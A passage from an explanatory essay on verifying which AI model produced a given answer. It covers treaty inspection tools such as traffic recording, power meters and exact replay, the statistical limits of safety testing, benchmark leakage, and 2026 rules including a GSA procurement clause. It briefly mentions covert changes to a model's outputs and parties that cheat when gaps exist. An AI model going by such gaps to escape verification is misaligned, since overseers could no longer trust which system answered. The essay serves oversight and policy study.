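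They therefore also consider equipment outside the chips. Devices that both sides have inspected could record random samples of the traffic between servers, and power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. Replays could run on a small "trusted cluster" that the verifier would supply and guard, while the inspected country would control what information leaves the room. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data center and the outside world. That record alone would not show what the machines compute for use inside the building.

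Exact replay is especially valuable here. Cankaya designed the batch-size method for a party that will cheat if it finds a gap but comply if it expects to be caught. Such a party can blame rounding noise for a small mismatch in a statistical test, but not when an honest replay would match bit for bit.

Baker and colleagues also discuss whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies, which need little new technology but may not work if the people involved are loyal or afraid. They say many of the technical tools have yet to be built or properly tested. The scheme is aimed at work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it would not necessarily catch a false claim about one engineer's answer.

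### What a closed chain would not show

If all four links hold, the engineer would know that the model tested in March wrote "The plan is safe" in June, under the same settings, and that nobody had hidden other answers. The plan may still be dangerous, because a correctly run model can give a wrong answer.

The model may also be unsafe in general. Zero approvals in 1,000 tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the test plans were a fair sample of the dangerous plans that people submit. At a 0.3% failure rate, the model would approve about 3,000 out of a million dangerous plans.

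The evaluation may be flawed. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Even a test with secret questions can fail to measure what users need. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examined eleven benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by citing sources or admitting uncertainty. The engineer would want that help when deciding whether to trust "The plan is safe."

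Ristea and Mavroudis divide any safety result into two claims: that some system passed the test, and that the system in use is the same one. A closed chain supports only the second claim. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about treaties. Inspectors could prove that a model scores below a limit on some test, but that doesn't make the limit sensible.

An auditor can also learn little from outputs about how a company manages its models. Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026) want audits to cover information security, how companies make safety decisions, and models that developers use only internally.

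### What the rules ask for

The rules that come closest in 2026 require reports, access and notice of changes. In the United States, the most specific is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. It took effect on October 19 and applies when the government buys a system that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature.

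During the consultation, the GSA asked whether the clause adequately addressed foreign-controlled models, where a change could "covertly affect" outputs while the contractor stayed the same. The June draft required 30 days' notice of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause also requires contractors to report material changes, and it lets the government run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time.

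MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final clause requires contractors to provide "commercially reasonable" means of tracing what the system did, including a summary of the steps it records. None of this is a commitment, an attestation or a proof of which model ran. The government has to rely on the contractor's account of any changes, and The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a company building on another firm's model may depend on that firm to learn what changed. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says the clause also excludes metadata and logs from the outputs it covers, which would probably exclude seeds and receipts.

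California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A system card can be accurate without naming a fixed version of the model, as OpenAI's for GPT-5 shows. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risk should give outside evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reports. This access helps evaluators test a model in March but doesn't help them verify which model produced an answer in June. Abraham and Bucknall write that European rules rely on terms such as "material change" without clearly defining when a developer has to disclose a change or test again.

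They recommend legal protection for researchers who benchmark a service in good faith, so that companies could not use terms of service to stop them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. Such evaluators could hash the weights they test and later compare the result with a hash of the weights on the production servers, if the company gave them access to both.
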